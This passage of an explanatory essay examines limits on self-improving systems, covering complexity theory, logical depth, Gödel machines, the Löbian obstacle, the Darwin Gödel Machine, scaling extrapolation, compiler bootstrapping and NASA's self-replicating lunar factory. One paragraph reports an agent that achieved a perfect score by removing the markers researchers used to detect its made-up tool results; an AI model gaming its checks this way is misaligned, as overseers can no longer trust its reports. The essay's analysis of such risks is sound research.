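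The proof works only if "cannot solve" means that the system could not solve X by any method, with any amount of time and memory. If it means that the system cannot solve X in a day with the memory it has, there is no contradiction, because the system can write a program that solves X in a day on a larger computer. *Complexity and Intelligence* compares reasoning like the proof's to concluding that Einstein's mother must have been a great physicist.

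The commenter who restated the argument also gives the main reply to it, that the machine may run much faster once built than it does in simulation. Suppose a successor uses 10,000 processors and its maker has one of the same kind. Work that keeps the successor fully busy for one day would take the maker 10,000 days, or about 27 years. The maker could in principle get every answer the successor gets, but most would come too late to be useful.

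Simulation also adds work. In 1966 the computer scientists Fred Hennie and Richard Stearns proved that a Turing machine with two tapes can efficiently simulate a machine with any larger number of tapes. If the original takes t steps, the simulation takes at most a constant times t log t.

A crude simulator keeps the contents of all the tapes on one tape and scans it at every step to find where the simulated machine is reading. In a computation of t steps, each scan may cover about t squares, so the total can reach t². Hennie and Stearns instead kept the reading position fixed and moved the contents past it in blocks of doubling size. A block of 1,024 squares has to move only about once in 1,024 steps, so each block size adds roughly the same small amount of work per step, and there are only about log₂ t sizes. For a trillion steps, log₂ t is about 40, so a computation that takes 17 minutes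 directly would take about 11 hours to simulate at the same speed, before multiplying by the constant factor.

Memory is a harder limit than time, because a slow machine can run a simulation for longer, but it still needs enough memory for the simulation's peak use. The usual methods of simulation need at least as much memory as the simulated machine is using, so a maker with 16 gigabytes and no external storage can't simulate a successor that really needs 2 terabytes. Simulation overhead can therefore prevent a maker from running its successor on its own hardware, and so from testing it that way, but it doesn't prevent the maker from writing the successor's program, as the trillion-number network shows.

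### What more time and memory make possible

The hierarchy theorems of the 1960s show that machines can solve more problems when given enough extra time or memory. For multi-tape Turing machines, the time hierarchy theorem says that some problem can be solved within g(n) steps on inputs of length n but not within f(n) steps, if g(n) grows faster than f(n) × log f(n). The logarithm comes from the slowdown in the Hennie–Stearns method for simulating a machine with any number of tapes on one with two. In the space hierarchy theorem, where f(n) and g(n) limit memory, g(n) only has to grow faster than f(n). Both theorems require limits that a machine can compute efficiently, as it can for all the usual ones.

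The proof constructs a machine, D, that disagrees with every program within the smaller time limit on at least one input. D reads the text of a program M, simulates M on that text for up to g(n) steps, and then gives the opposite answer. If M runs within the smaller limit, D has time to finish the simulation on a long enough version of M's text, so their answers differ. Therefore, no program within the smaller limit can solve the same problem as D.

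For example, some problems can be solved in n³ steps but not in any fixed multiple of n² steps. For an input of length 1,000, n³ is a billion and n² is a million. A program that solves such a problem can have a fixed and fairly short text, so a maker limited to n² steps can write the program even though it can't solve the problem within that limit.

These theorems limit what a program can do when it runs. A successor with only its maker's time and memory can't solve every problem that could be solved with more, however well its code is written. But they don't show that any particular improvement needs a bigger computer. The problems used in the proofs are artificial, and the results concern how the time and memory needed grow as inputs get longer, so they don't show how much a task of one fixed size needs.

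Yampolskiy's survey describes other limits on what a running system can achieve. Factors such as the speed of light and quantum noise cap computation, though he thinks current systems are very far below the cap. Some problems, such as checkers, are already completely solved and leave nothing to improve, and others can't be solved by any program.

He also argues that for certain hard problems, better approximate solutions will come only from more hardware, but better methods can improve them too. One standard hard problem is to find the shortest tour of many cities. Always going to the nearest unvisited city typically gives a tour about 25% longer than the best one, while more sophisticated methods come within a few percent on the same computer.

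Software gains on fixed hardware can still run out quickly. Yampolskiy describes a program that makes other programs faster and is then applied to its own code. It might speed itself up by 20% the first time, 3% the second, and not at all after a few more rounds. The program stops getting faster because its method can find no more improvements, even if plenty of memory is left.

### Successors that take a long time to compute

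A closed maker could search for a successor instead of starting with a long description of one. Yampolskiy describes a method that goes through every possible piece of source code up to some length and picks one that provably improves on the current program. The search program can be short, and its result can be described briefly as the first candidate that passes the test. But the search can take too much computing time. There are about 10³⁰ candidates of just 100 bits, roughly the length of a dozen typed characters, and a computer that checked 10¹⁸ of them per second would need about 40,000 years.

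The physicist Charles Bennett devised a measure called logical depth that takes this time into account. An object's depth is the number of steps taken by the fastest program that produces it, counting only programs that are longer than the shortest one by at most a small chosen allowance, such as 100 bits. Without the limit on length, every object would be shallow, because a program could contain the whole object and print it. If only the shortest program counted, the depth could be misleadingly large, because a program one bit longer might run a million times faster.

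A row of ones is shallow, because a short program prints it quickly. A random string is also shallow, since its shortest program is little more than a copy of the string. The winner of the tournament among 10⁴⁴ organisms may be very deep, because there may be no short program that produces it except one that runs the tournament.

Under what Bennett calls the slow growth law, a fast deterministic process cannot turn shallow objects into deep ones, and a fast random process can do so only with low probability (*What increases when a self organizing system organizes itself*, 2012). To see why, suppose a short program turned a shallow object into a deep one in an hour. Quickly producing the shallow object and then running the program would be a fast recipe for the deep one. Unless that recipe were much longer than necessary, the object would not actually be deep.

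Bennett illustrates the law with a bottle of sterile nutrient, which is unlikely to turn suddenly into bacteria because bacteria are the result of a very long history. The second law of thermodynamics allows the change, since it lowers the free energy, as crystallisation does. Once someone adds a few live bacteria, the bottle can fill with them quickly. Copying a deep object is fast even when producing the first one was slow, and von Neumann's copier duplicates an instruction tape without repeating the work of writing it.

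A maker can therefore pass its own depth on to its successor with little computation, but roughly speaking, it can't add more depth than the number of steps it performs. Suppose a successor contains the results of 10²⁵ steps of computation that no short program can avoid, and the maker performs 10¹⁵ steps per second. Starting from shallow material, the maker needs about 317 years. A thousand such makers would need about four months if they could divide the work perfectly. If the maker already contains the results of 90% of that computation, it needs about 32 years by itself. It could also obtain a deep object from outside, such as a genome or a library, and avoid repeating the computation that produced it.

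The slow growth law limits building a successor when that takes a long computation, as training does. It sets a requirement on the total computation used to build the successor, but it doesn't limit the successor's size or the resources needed to run it, because a very deep program can be small and fast.

### Can self-modification improve prediction?

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, applies the distinction between closed and open systems to prediction. He is responding to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that a machine might improve its own intelligence at an accelerating rate. In Bostrom's model, the rate of improvement equals effort divided by "recalcitrance", the system's resistance to improvement. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall points out that if recalcitrance rises in step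 with effort, the rate of improvement levels off and there is no intelligence explosion.

The outcome depends on how fast recalcitrance rises. If it rises with the square root of intelligence while effort rises in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows as the square of time, which is slower than exponential growth but still accelerating.

Benthall then asks how far a system could improve its predictions by changing only itself. He considers an ideal reasoner that starts with a probability for each hypothesis, called a prior, and updates those probabilities as data arrive. Four things determine how well it predicts:

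| Factor | What limits it, according to Benthall |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of the calculation | A perfectly accurate update |
| Speed of the calculation | The hardware |
| Prior | The system can't improve it intelligently without data |
| Data | No fixed limit, but the system has to get them from outside |

He concludes that self-modification alone is too limited to produce an intelligence explosion, and that a system would mainly need faster hardware and better data.

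The limits are real, but Benthall doesn't estimate how far a system would be from reaching them. Suppose a program has to calculate the chance of rain in 40 days, and each day's weather depends only on the previous day's. One method adds up the probabilities of every possible sequence of wet and dry days over the first 39 days, of which there are about 550 billion. Another works forward one day at a time, with four multiplications per day, or about 160 in all. Both give exactly the same answer. A program that switched from the first method to the second would run far faster without any new data or hardware, although it could make that gain only once.

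Benthall also understates what better software can do, because he treats speed and accuracy as separate limits. Exact answers often take too much computation, so practical programs use approximations, and a faster method allows a better approximation in the same time. How much a program can gain depends on how inefficient it is to begin with, which his model leaves out.

His argument about data is stronger. A program can't find out how an unseen coin landed by rewriting its code. But the need for outside data varies with the subject. The Go program can generate useful data by playing against itself, because the rules fully specify the game. A program that predicts the effects of a new drug can't generate all the evidence it needs internally, because it doesn't have a complete set of rules for the human body.

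Benthall acknowledges that his argument isn't decisive. If a system can acquire hardware and data, its progress depends on how hard they are to get, which he says can't be determined without a model of the system's environment. If they are hard to get, he would expect further improvements to become harder as the system becomes more intelligent, but he doesn't show that they are hard to get in real environments.

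## How can a system test a successor that it cannot run?

A maker that lacks the memory to run its successor can try to prove that the successor is better, simulate how it will behave, or test smaller versions of it.

### Proof in place of a test run

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will pay. The machine has a limited life, and a utility function gives a value to what remains of it, such as the total reward the machine can expect. It works as follows:

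1. The initial software has a problem solver, which deals with the outside world, and a proof searcher. They share the same hardware.
2. The proof searcher starts with axioms that describe the hardware, the initial software, the utility function and whatever the designer assumes about the environment.
3. The searcher tries out programs that build proofs from these axioms. These programs can also write a candidate rewrite, called *switchprog*.
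4. The searcher checks whether a proof has reached a "target theorem", which states that running *switchprog* at a time t₁ gives more utility than carrying on with the present software.
5. If t₁ is still in the future, the machine waits until then and runs *switchprog*, which can replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.

If the machine keeps its present software, it also keeps searching for rewrites. The target theorem therefore compares *switchprog* with every better rewrite the search might find later, so a machine that has proved the theorem gains nothing by waiting. Schmidhuber calls a rewrite justified by this proof globally optimal, given the utility function and a consistent set of axioms.

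Schmidhuber notes that testing a lifelong behaviour directly would use up the machine's whole life, whereas checking a finished proof is quick. The machine can justify a change without calculating how good either option is. For a faster subroutine, it only has to prove that the time saved exceeds the time installation takes.

A system can also prove things about hardware that doesn't exist yet. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, a machine that will last 100 years proves that it will gain by spending ten of them building a faster computer from materials around it. If it gets no reward during construction, and its reward is otherwise proportional to the computation it does, the new computer has to be more than 100/90 (about 1.11) times as fast as the old one.

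Finding the proof takes the most computation. Schmidhuber's initial searcher divides its time among proof-building programs according to their length, and in a binary language each extra bit halves a program's share. If the right program is 40 bits long and runs for a million steps, the search takes roughly 2⁴⁰ × 10⁶, or about 10¹⁸ steps. A computer that performs 10¹² steps per second would need about 13 days, or about 36,500 years if the program were 60 bits long. The machine can speed up its searcher, but only after the original searcher has found a proof that the change helps.

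More computing power doesn't remove every limit. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms that a machine could list and that is strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A Gödel machine has to ignore any improvement whose value it can't prove.

The axioms about the environment may also be wrong. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Bill Hibbard points out that an agent of this kind has to assume probabilities for the environments it might be in, so its proofs about the world are no more reliable than statistical calculations. A maker can prove that a routine always returns a sorted list, because it can define "sorted". To prove that a new network will give better medical advice, it would need axioms about diseases and patients, and the proof would guarantee nothing if those axioms were false.

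### A successor that also relies on proofs

Another difficulty arises when the successor will act on its own proofs. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff analysed this difficulty in a 2013 paper on "tiling" agents, which build successors that work the same way they do. Each agent takes an action only if it can prove that the action achieves a goal, and building another agent counts as an action.

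Agent 1 can't list everything that Agent 2 will do, especially if Agent 2 is more capable. It needs a general guarantee that whenever Agent 2 proves that an action achieves the goal, the action really does. If both use the same proof system T, then T has to prove, for every statement φ of this kind:

If T proves φ, then φ.

Martin Löb showed in 1955 that T can prove this only for statements that it can prove anyway. His argument goes roughly like this:

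1. Using Gödel's methods, construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "if T proves L, then φ".
2. If T proves L, then T also proves that it proves L, and from these two facts it can derive φ. T can check this reasoning itself, so it proves "if T proves L, then T proves φ".
3. Suppose that T also proves "if T proves φ, then φ". Together with step 2, this gives "if T proves L, then φ", which is equivalent to L. So T proves L.
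4. Since T proves L, it also proves that it proves L, and therefore it proves φ.

Agent 1 could therefore give the guarantee only if T already proved that every possible action achieves the goal, which would make Agent 2's judgement unnecessary. This difficulty is called the Löbian obstacle.

Agent 1 can still approve a successor with a weaker proof system. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀₀ can approve one that uses T₉₉, which can approve one that uses T₉₈. The chain ends with an agent that uses T₀, which can't approve any successor of this kind. As in the argument that von Neumann rejected, the maker needs everything its successor has plus something more, which here is an axiom.

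An agent that uses the weaker theory T₉₉ can still have a million times its maker's hardware and do better at every ordinary task. A designer who wants a hundred generations can start from T₁₀₀, and Chalmers's argument for superintelligence requires only about that many. The number of levels matters more for a machine that changes itself constantly. If it approved one change per second, it would use up a million levels in less than twelve days.

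Yudkowsky and Herreshoff proposed parametric polymorphism as a way to avoid counting down. It replaces the numbered level with a symbol, κ, for an unspecified number, so every agent in the chain can use the same system. In the discussion of *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, one participant suspected that the chain would still end when some agent discovered its number had run out. Another replied that the agents never discover anything about κ and can always build agents like themselves. The known constructions of this sort cover agents that accept any adequate plan or improve on a fallback plan, but not agents that look for the best plan.

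Other repairs weaken what the first agent has to affirm. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), the mathematician Nik Weaver adds "assertibility" to the logic and lets the second agent think but not act. For a machine that modifies itself, that could mean barring it from changing part of its source code. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) defines belief so weakly that Löb's theorem can't be derived for it, so agents have strong evidence instead of proof. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) considers reasoners that estimate quantities from arguments and revise the estimates when new arguments appear. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to apply to them, and the paper finds it plausible, though unproved, that such a reasoner could rely on its own future conclusions.

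None of these is a general solution. In *Understanding Trust*, Abram Demski argues that a desirable property usually can't pass from agent to agent on its own, because the argument that it will persist relies on other properties that must also persist. He therefore studies whole designs. The obstacle applies only to makers that insist on proving their successors' reasoning sound. A maker that accepts good evidence instead can proceed, at some risk of error.

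### Self-simulation

A program that can't prove much about its successor might still learn something by simulating its own operation and changing what works badly. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) argue in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that this ability is self-improving AI's counterpart to von Neumann's critical size.

Their construction uses the second recursion theorem, which the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938. The theorem guarantees that for any program f that takes source code as input, always finishes and outputs source code, there is a program e that does exactly what the program f(e) does. For example, if f turns any text x into a program that prints x, then e prints its own source code. Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine corresponds to an f that turns a description into a program for building the machine described.

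Zhang and colleagues define f to simulate the program x for at most T steps, score the result with an evaluator V, and pass the score and x to a modifier M, which outputs a changed version of x. By Kleene's theorem, there is a program ω that does this to its own code. ω outputs the next program, which does the same in turn. The limit T is necessary because the theorem requires f to always finish, and a simulation without a limit might never finish.

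The limit also restricts how much of itself a program can examine. If simulating one step takes ten steps, a program that can run for a million steps can examine at most 100,000 steps of its own run. It can apply the same simulator to a candidate successor. A short simulation needs little memory, because a simple machine can reach only about T memory cells in T steps. A small maker can therefore catch faults that appear early. But a network of a trillion numbers may have to use all of them to produce one word, and a simulation that stops before then shows almost nothing about the network's quality.

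Two of the theorems concern what such a program can change. One is that some finite series of self-modifications leads from ω to any source code. In the proof, the program counts through all possible strings until it reaches the target, which could take about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps for a 1,000-bit string. The proof also uses a modifier chosen to suit the target. A program with fixed M and V follows only one path if it receives no outside input, so the theorem describes what the design can express and doesn't show that any particular program will reach a better version.

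The other theorem underlies the claim that complete self-improvement needs introspection. A finite system that can work out and carry out any chosen edit to any part of itself must be able to produce its own full source code, including the parts it leaves unchanged. It can't hold a literal copy of itself as one of its parts, because the copy would be as long as the whole. So it must contain a description of its working parts and machinery that expands this description, as von Neumann's machine does.

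The proof assumes that the system isn't given its source code. Ordinary programs don't meet this condition, since they can read their own files through the operating system. Zhang and colleagues accept this exception but regard such a program as dependent on outside support. The theorem therefore applies to a closed system with complete control over itself. It doesn't show that a program with access to its files, or a laboratory with access to a model's weights (the numbers learned in training), needs to simulate itself before it can build something better. Zhang and colleagues' broader claim, that sustained self-improvement requires this architecture from the start, is a conjecture.

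They also prove that no procedure can always determine whether a successor is an improvement, if improvement means reaching some level of performance. The proof applies Rice's theorem, a general result about what programs can determine about other programs. Suppose a successor first runs an arbitrary program q and performs excellently if q ever stops. This successor is an improvement only if q stops. A procedure that could always identify improvements would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

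An imperfect judge can approve the successors it understands and reject the rest. It will reject some real improvements, which may slow the chain of successors without ending it. Schmidhuber had already noted that Rice's theorem concerns infinite classes of functions, whereas a real machine encounters a limited number of events. Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by judging only what happens within T steps. When they replace V with a proof checker and M with a proof searcher, their program is equivalent to a Gödel machine, so it has the same guarantee and also depends on finding proofs.

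Zhang and colleagues review other researchers' experiments on introspection in current language models and find mixed results. In one study, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model that had learned from records of that behaviour. Another study compared 21 models and found no sign that a model had special access to its own grammatical judgements. A model also can't normally read or alter its own weights while it runs. At one number per token, a trillion weights would fill a million-token context window a million times. Zhang and colleagues call current abilities "quasi-introspection" and conclude that the evidence doesn't establish complete introspection. This is a weaker claim than saying that these models can't have it. Predicting one's own behaviour is also a different task from predicting the behaviour of a larger successor.

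### Trying out the successor

Most working systems rely on trial. The best known is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues presented in 2025. Like Schmidhuber's design, it is a program that edits its own code, but it does not require proof. The program is a coding agent, made up of a language model and the software that supplies its tools and organises its work. The agent rewrites this software while the language model stays fixed.

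The search begins with an archive of one agent. In each round, the system picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The parent examines records of failed tasks, proposes a change and edits a copy of its own code. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks. If it still works as a coding agent, it joins the archive even when it scores below its parent, because a poor agent may lead to a good one several changes later.

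Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, and in a separate run from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. Jenny Zhang and colleagues estimate that one search on SWE-bench cost about $22,000 and that testing one agent on 60 tasks cost about $350, so the search cost about as much as 63 of these tests.

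If the first and best agents each cost $6 per attempt, the cost per solved task falls from $30 to $12, and the search pays for itself after about 1,200 solved tasks. The system can test agents one after another, so nearly all of the $22,000 is a total requirement. The peak requirement is hardly more than what one agent needs to run, and each new agent uses the same language model as its parent. The experiment shows that a system can find a better version of itself by trial, but it doesn't test a successor that needs much more hardware than its maker.

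The agent with the highest score isn't necessarily the best parent. Wang, Piękos and colleagues, in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found a mismatch between how well an agent codes and how much its descendants improve. Suppose agent A scores 50% and its descendants average 48%, while agent B scores 45% and its descendants average 55%. A search that chooses by the agents' own scores picks A, but B is the better starting point. Wang and colleagues therefore judge an agent by the results of its whole line of descent. This takes more trials per agent, because an agent needs descendants before its line can be measured.

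Other successors to the Darwin Gödel Machine change more of the process. In the Red Queen Gödel Machine, described by Zhang and colleagues, the evaluators evolve along with the agents, but only within limited periods that keep the target reasonably stable. Hyperagents can also edit the code that creates new agents. According to Philipp Schmid's *Recursive Self-Improvement*, some of their changes, such as better memory storage, helped in later runs and on other tasks. The agents could not edit the code that scored them.

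Keeping the scoring code out of reach is sensible, because an agent that can edit its test can raise its score without improving. In a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, researchers tried to stop agents from making up the results of their tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect made-up results. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) describes an earlier design with a similar precaution, in which the system cannot rewrite the part that manages its motivations.

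Testing by trial becomes more expensive as improvements get smaller. On 60 tasks, an agent that succeeds half the time has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, which is too large to reliably detect a 2-point improvement. If two agents attempt separate random sets of tasks, each needs about 5,000 tasks to reduce the standard error of the difference to 1 point. At $6 per task, that is $30,000 per agent, more than the whole Darwin Gödel Machine run cost. Giving both agents the same tasks usually reduces the number needed, but small gains still take far more testing than large ones.

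### Small experiments and large successors

When a successor is too large to run repeatedly, its maker can test a change on small versions and extrapolate. Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch program uses this method to improve the training of language models. An agent changes the training code, trains a model for a few minutes, and keeps the change if the model gets better at predicting text it hasn't seen. *Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that about 700 experiments produced about 20 changes that transferred to larger models. Together, these changes cut the time needed to match the quality of GPT-2, an early language model, by 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours.

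A more careful approach is to train models at several sizes and project the trend. Suppose a developer compares an old training method with a new one, measuring error as the amount above the lowest level that either method could reach. With every tenfold increase in computation, the old method's error falls to 80% of its previous value, and the new method's falls to 82%.

| Computation | Error, old method | Error, new method |
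|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.900 |
| 100 | 0.640 | 0.605 |
| 10,000 | 0.410 | 0.407 |
| 100,000 | 0.328 | 0.334 |

A developer who looks only at the smallest models will choose the new method and end up with a slightly worse large model. Testing both methods at 1, 10 and 100 units would reveal the trend. These tests would use 222 units in total, or about 0.2% of one run at 100,000 units. But the measurements have to be precise. If the developer estimates the new method's rate at 81% instead of 82%, the predicted error at 100,000 units is 0.314, and the new method wrongly appears to be better.

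Extrapolation also fails when the small versions give no usable signal. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right. A model that gets each step right half the time completes about one task in 1,000, while one that gets each step right 90% of the time completes about 35%. Testing small models on whole tasks would show almost no successes, leaving no trend to project. Scoring individual steps would show progress much earlier, as long as the steps are equally hard and fail independently. Some improvements in training methods appear only at large scale, so no small test will find them.

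Testing many changes also produces false winners. If 700 useless changes each have a 5% chance of passing by luck, about 35 will pass. Retesting the changes that pass removes most of these, and a final test on a larger model can catch some changes that help only small models.

### Tests that need the full environment

A successor that doesn't fit in its maker's working memory may still fit on a disk. Suppose the maker has 16 gigabytes of memory and the successor is a 2-terabyte network that uses all its numbers for each word. The maker then has to read the whole network from disk for each word. At 5 gigabytes per second, that takes 400 seconds per word, or between four and five days for an answer of 1,000 words. The maker can work on 60 answers in parallel in about the same time if its processor keeps up and the intermediate results fit in memory. With enough storage and time, the maker can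 therefore test the complete successor on much less hardware than normal use would need.

Running the successor slowly doesn't help when the maker also wants to test its speed, as with a system that controls a vehicle. It also can't reveal faults that depend on many machines working together. If each processor fails once in 10,000 days on average, a test with ten processors will have a failure about once in 1,000 days, while a system with 10,000 processors will have about one a day. Testers can cause failures deliberately, but only the kinds they have thought of. To find other kinds, or effects that arise only when the successor deals with millions of users at once, they need an environment about as large as the successor's.

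If the successor is ever going to run at full size, an environment that can run it has to exist anyway. The maker can test the successor there and keep the old system available in case the test fails, so the final test needn't raise the peak requirement much above what the successor needs to run. Building successors that turn out to be no better than the old system uses more resources than the final test adds.

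If one candidate in ten is an improvement and each takes 100 machine-days to build, finding an improvement takes about 1,000 machine-days on average. Suppose a small test takes one machine-day, passes every improvement and rejects 90% of the other candidates. Testing ten candidates takes 10 machine-days, and on average 1.9 go on to a full build, so finding an improvement takes about 200 machine-days. If the test also rejects half of the improvements, the maker has to test twice as many candidates to find one, and the average rises to about 300 machine-days.

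## What did small systems that built larger ones take from outside?

Programmers have long used small programs to build much larger ones, and engineers have designed factories that would grow from a small "seed" of starting equipment. In each case, we can ask how much of the finished system comes from the seed and how much from its support environment.

### How a compiler compiles itself

A compiler is a program that translates source code, which people can read, into the machine code that a processor runs. Programmers often write a compiler in the same language that it compiles, so that it can translate its own source code. This looks circular, because nobody can use the source code until they have a working compiler. Programmers get around the problem in steps:

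1. They write a compiler for a small part of the language, either directly in machine code or in another language that already has a compiler.
2. Using only that part of the language, they write a fuller compiler and translate it with the first one.
3. They rewrite the fuller compiler in the complete language and translate it with the compiler from step 2. From then on, each version can compile the next.

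A compiler can also produce a faster version of itself. Suppose a compiler takes 60 minutes to translate its own source code, and a programmer adds an improvement that makes all translated programs finish in 20% less time. The old compiler translates the new source in 60 minutes. The resulting compiler produces faster programs but still runs at the old speed, because the old compiler translated it. It therefore takes another 60 minutes to translate the same source. The compiler produced by this second translation needs only 48 minutes. A third translation changes nothing, because the whole gain came from the programmer's improvement.

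A cross-compiler runs on one kind of machine and produces programs for another. Suppose people have a compiler on an old machine, A, and want one for a new machine, B, which has a different processor and no software.

1. They change the compiler's source code so that it produces instructions for B instead of A.
2. On A, they translate this source with the existing compiler. The result runs on A but produces programs for B.
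3. Still on A, they translate the same source again with the cross-compiler from step 2. This gives them a compiler that runs on B and produces programs for B.

Computer A can't run the compiler it has just built for computer B, but it only needs enough memory to translate the compiler's source code, regardless of how much memory the compiler will use on B. The translation can still take a lot of memory, which is one reason programmers more often cross-compile from a large computer to a small device.

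### From 357 bytes to a modern compiler

GNU Guix is a free operating-system distribution that builds its programs from source code. Such distributions normally start from ready-made programs, including a compiler and basic tools. In 2023 the Guix developers replaced almost all of these with a single 357-byte program. According to Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap*, more than 22,000 software packages now trace back to it. The program's size depends on the version. The documentation for *stage0-posix*, the collection of early stages that Guix uses, gives 256 bytes.

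The developers wanted a starting point that people could check. The Guix manual puts the usual ready-made programs at about 250 megabytes, which is far too much for anyone to inspect for hidden malicious code. The new chain runs roughly as follows:

1. The seed, hex0, turns pairs of hexadecimal digits into bytes and ignores comments. For example, it turns the digits 58 into a byte with the value 88. Its own source code is a list of such digits, so it can build itself.
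2. hex0 builds hex1, and several other small programs follow. They let programmers write labels instead of working out memory addresses, and names instead of numeric codes for instructions.
3. With these tools, the chain builds compilers for a small part of C, a widely used programming language. The last of them is M2-Planet.
4. M2-Planet compiles Mes, an interpreter for the language Scheme. Mes consists of about 5,000 lines of simple C, and it runs a C compiler written in Scheme.
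5. That compiler translates TinyCC, a small C compiler that handles more of the language and can compile itself.
6. TinyCC leads to version 2.95.3 of GCC, the GNU Compiler Collection, which dates from 2001.
7. Further steps lead to GCC 4.9.4, from 2016, and then to the rest of the system.

The chain goes through old versions because newer ones take more to build. GCC has needed a C++ compiler to build it since version 4.8.0, released in 2013, and the GNU C library has needed Python since 2018. These requirements hardly matter to someone who already has the tools, but because of them nobody can go straight from a very simple compiler to the latest one. The requirements have grown with each generation, as in the growth version of the overhead argument, but the chain still works because people kept the source code of the intermediate versions.

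### What the seed's size leaves out

| What the build needs | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| A 357-byte program | The seed |
| Source code for every later stage | Programmers, over several decades |
| A program of about 25 megabytes that directs the builds | A ready-made file supplied with Guix |
| A kernel, the core of an operating system | The host computer's copy of Linux |
| Processor, memory, storage and electricity | The host computer and its owner |

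The program that directs the builds is about 73,000 times as large as the seed, and the Guix developers say they still have to eliminate it. Another project, *live-bootstrap*, also builds a kernel from a tiny seed, but its documentation notes that someone must still prepare the process on another system first. Even if that problem were solved, somebody would have to supply the hardware. The developers of *stage0-posix* are looking for hardware designers to extend the chain down to the transistors.

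Most of the information comes from the source code. Guix's 357-byte seed contains 2,856 bits, while GCC has millions of lines of code. The seed reads and translates instructions that people have already written. This is consistent with the limit on what a program can write, because that limit allows for whatever the program reads as input.

The host computer also has enough memory from the start to compile GCC, which takes far more than building hex0. If the system is just the 357-byte seed, premise 3 of the overhead argument is false, because the seed uses a computer and source code that it doesn't contain. If the system includes the computer and source code, premise 2 is false instead.

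### Closure

For a factory, the corresponding question is how much of its own parts, energy and information it can supply. Engineers call this closure. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, the report of a NASA summer study held in 1980, divide it into three requirements:

- Matter closure: the system can process materials in every way that building a copy of itself requires.
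- Energy closure: it can generate enough energy, in the right form, to power the work.
- Information closure: it can direct and control all the work.

A system with full closure still takes in sunlight and ore, but it collects and processes them without help. A completely isolated system could not keep copying itself without breaking the laws of thermodynamics.

Closure also depends on quantity and speed. A factory may be able to make every part of its copy, but if the copy needs 10,000 bearings and the factory makes 2,000 a year, the copy will take at least five years to finish.

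A factory's closure depends on what people deliver to it. Freitas and Gilbreath imagine a robot that "reproduces" by inserting a fuse into another, otherwise finished robot. They propose a development programme that starts with a robot assembling a copy of itself from supplied parts, much as von Neumann's machine does in its reservoir. Later the robot would get only metal bars and sheets, and in the last phase only soil and ore. Each phase is harder because the system needs more machines to do what its suppliers did before, and it must be able to build those machines too.

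The need for additional machines raises a version of the overhead argument. A factory that can't make one of its parts needs a new machine to make it, that machine may contain other parts the factory can't make, and so on. Freitas and Gilbreath point out that the outcome depends on how many new parts each existing part requires on average. Suppose a design has 1,000 kinds of part, and each kind requires an average of half a new kind. The total is 1,000 + 500 + 250 + …, which approaches 2,000. If each kind requires 0.9 new kinds, the total approaches 10,000. If each requires one or more, the list never ends and the factory can't achieve closure.

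The average can fall below one because machines share parts and one machine can make many of them. For example, a lathe can make the shafts for another lathe. The list does end somewhere, since the world's factories together build all the machines that factories use. But Freitas and Gilbreath wrote that the smallest self-sufficient "machine economy" was unknown.

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, cites Henry Ford's River Rouge complex as an example of nearly complete closure on a single site. The complex took in iron ore, coal and rubber and produced finished cars. This was closure for making cars, but to replicate itself, the complex would also have had to make its own furnaces, presses and machine tools. Its workers also supplied much of the control.

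### NASA's lunar factory

The 1980 study designed a factory that would grow from 100 tonnes of equipment landed on the Moon. Robots would dig up lunar soil, a chemical plant would extract useful elements, and other machines would make parts and assemble them. After a year of setup, the factory would produce 100 tonnes of its own components per working year.

| | What the seed supplies | What the surroundings supply |
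|---|---|---|
| Matter | 100 tonnes of machinery | About 4,500 tonnes of soil per copy |
| Energy | Solar cells that generate about 1.7 megawatts | Sunlight |
| Information | Computers with about 272 billion bits of memory | The original design and, if necessary, remote control from Earth |

Freitas and Gilbreath chose a 100-tonne seed partly because they expected NASA could land that much, roughly the payload of four Apollo missions. They also found that some equipment can't be made much smaller. The smallest practical chemical plant of the type they wanted weighs about 1 tonne, and their design has two of 1.25 tonnes each. A seed half the size would therefore need a different design, even if it had more time. The components total between 63 and 146 tonnes, figures they describe as crude estimates.

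The amount of soil depends on which elements the factory uses. If an element makes up a share O of the factory and a share I of the soil, and the chemical plant recovers a share E of it, then each tonne of factory requires

R = O ÷ (E × I)

tonnes of soil. For example, lunar soil contains 14.4 parts per million of copper, and the study assumes that the plant recovers 93% of each element. If copper made up just 0.1% of the factory, the plant would need about 75 tonnes of soil per tonne of factory. The same mass of aluminium would take only about 16 kilograms of soil, and the lunar design uses aluminium for its wiring.

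The plant can extract many elements from the same soil, so the element with the highest R determines how much soil it needs. A factory with the mix of 84 elements that American industry used in the 1970s would need 2,984 tonnes of soil per tonne of factory. The lunar design uses 18 elements and needs 45 tonnes. In both cases, 14 tonnes of soil or less would supply more than 90% of the factory's mass, so most of the digging and processing would go into obtaining small amounts of rare elements.

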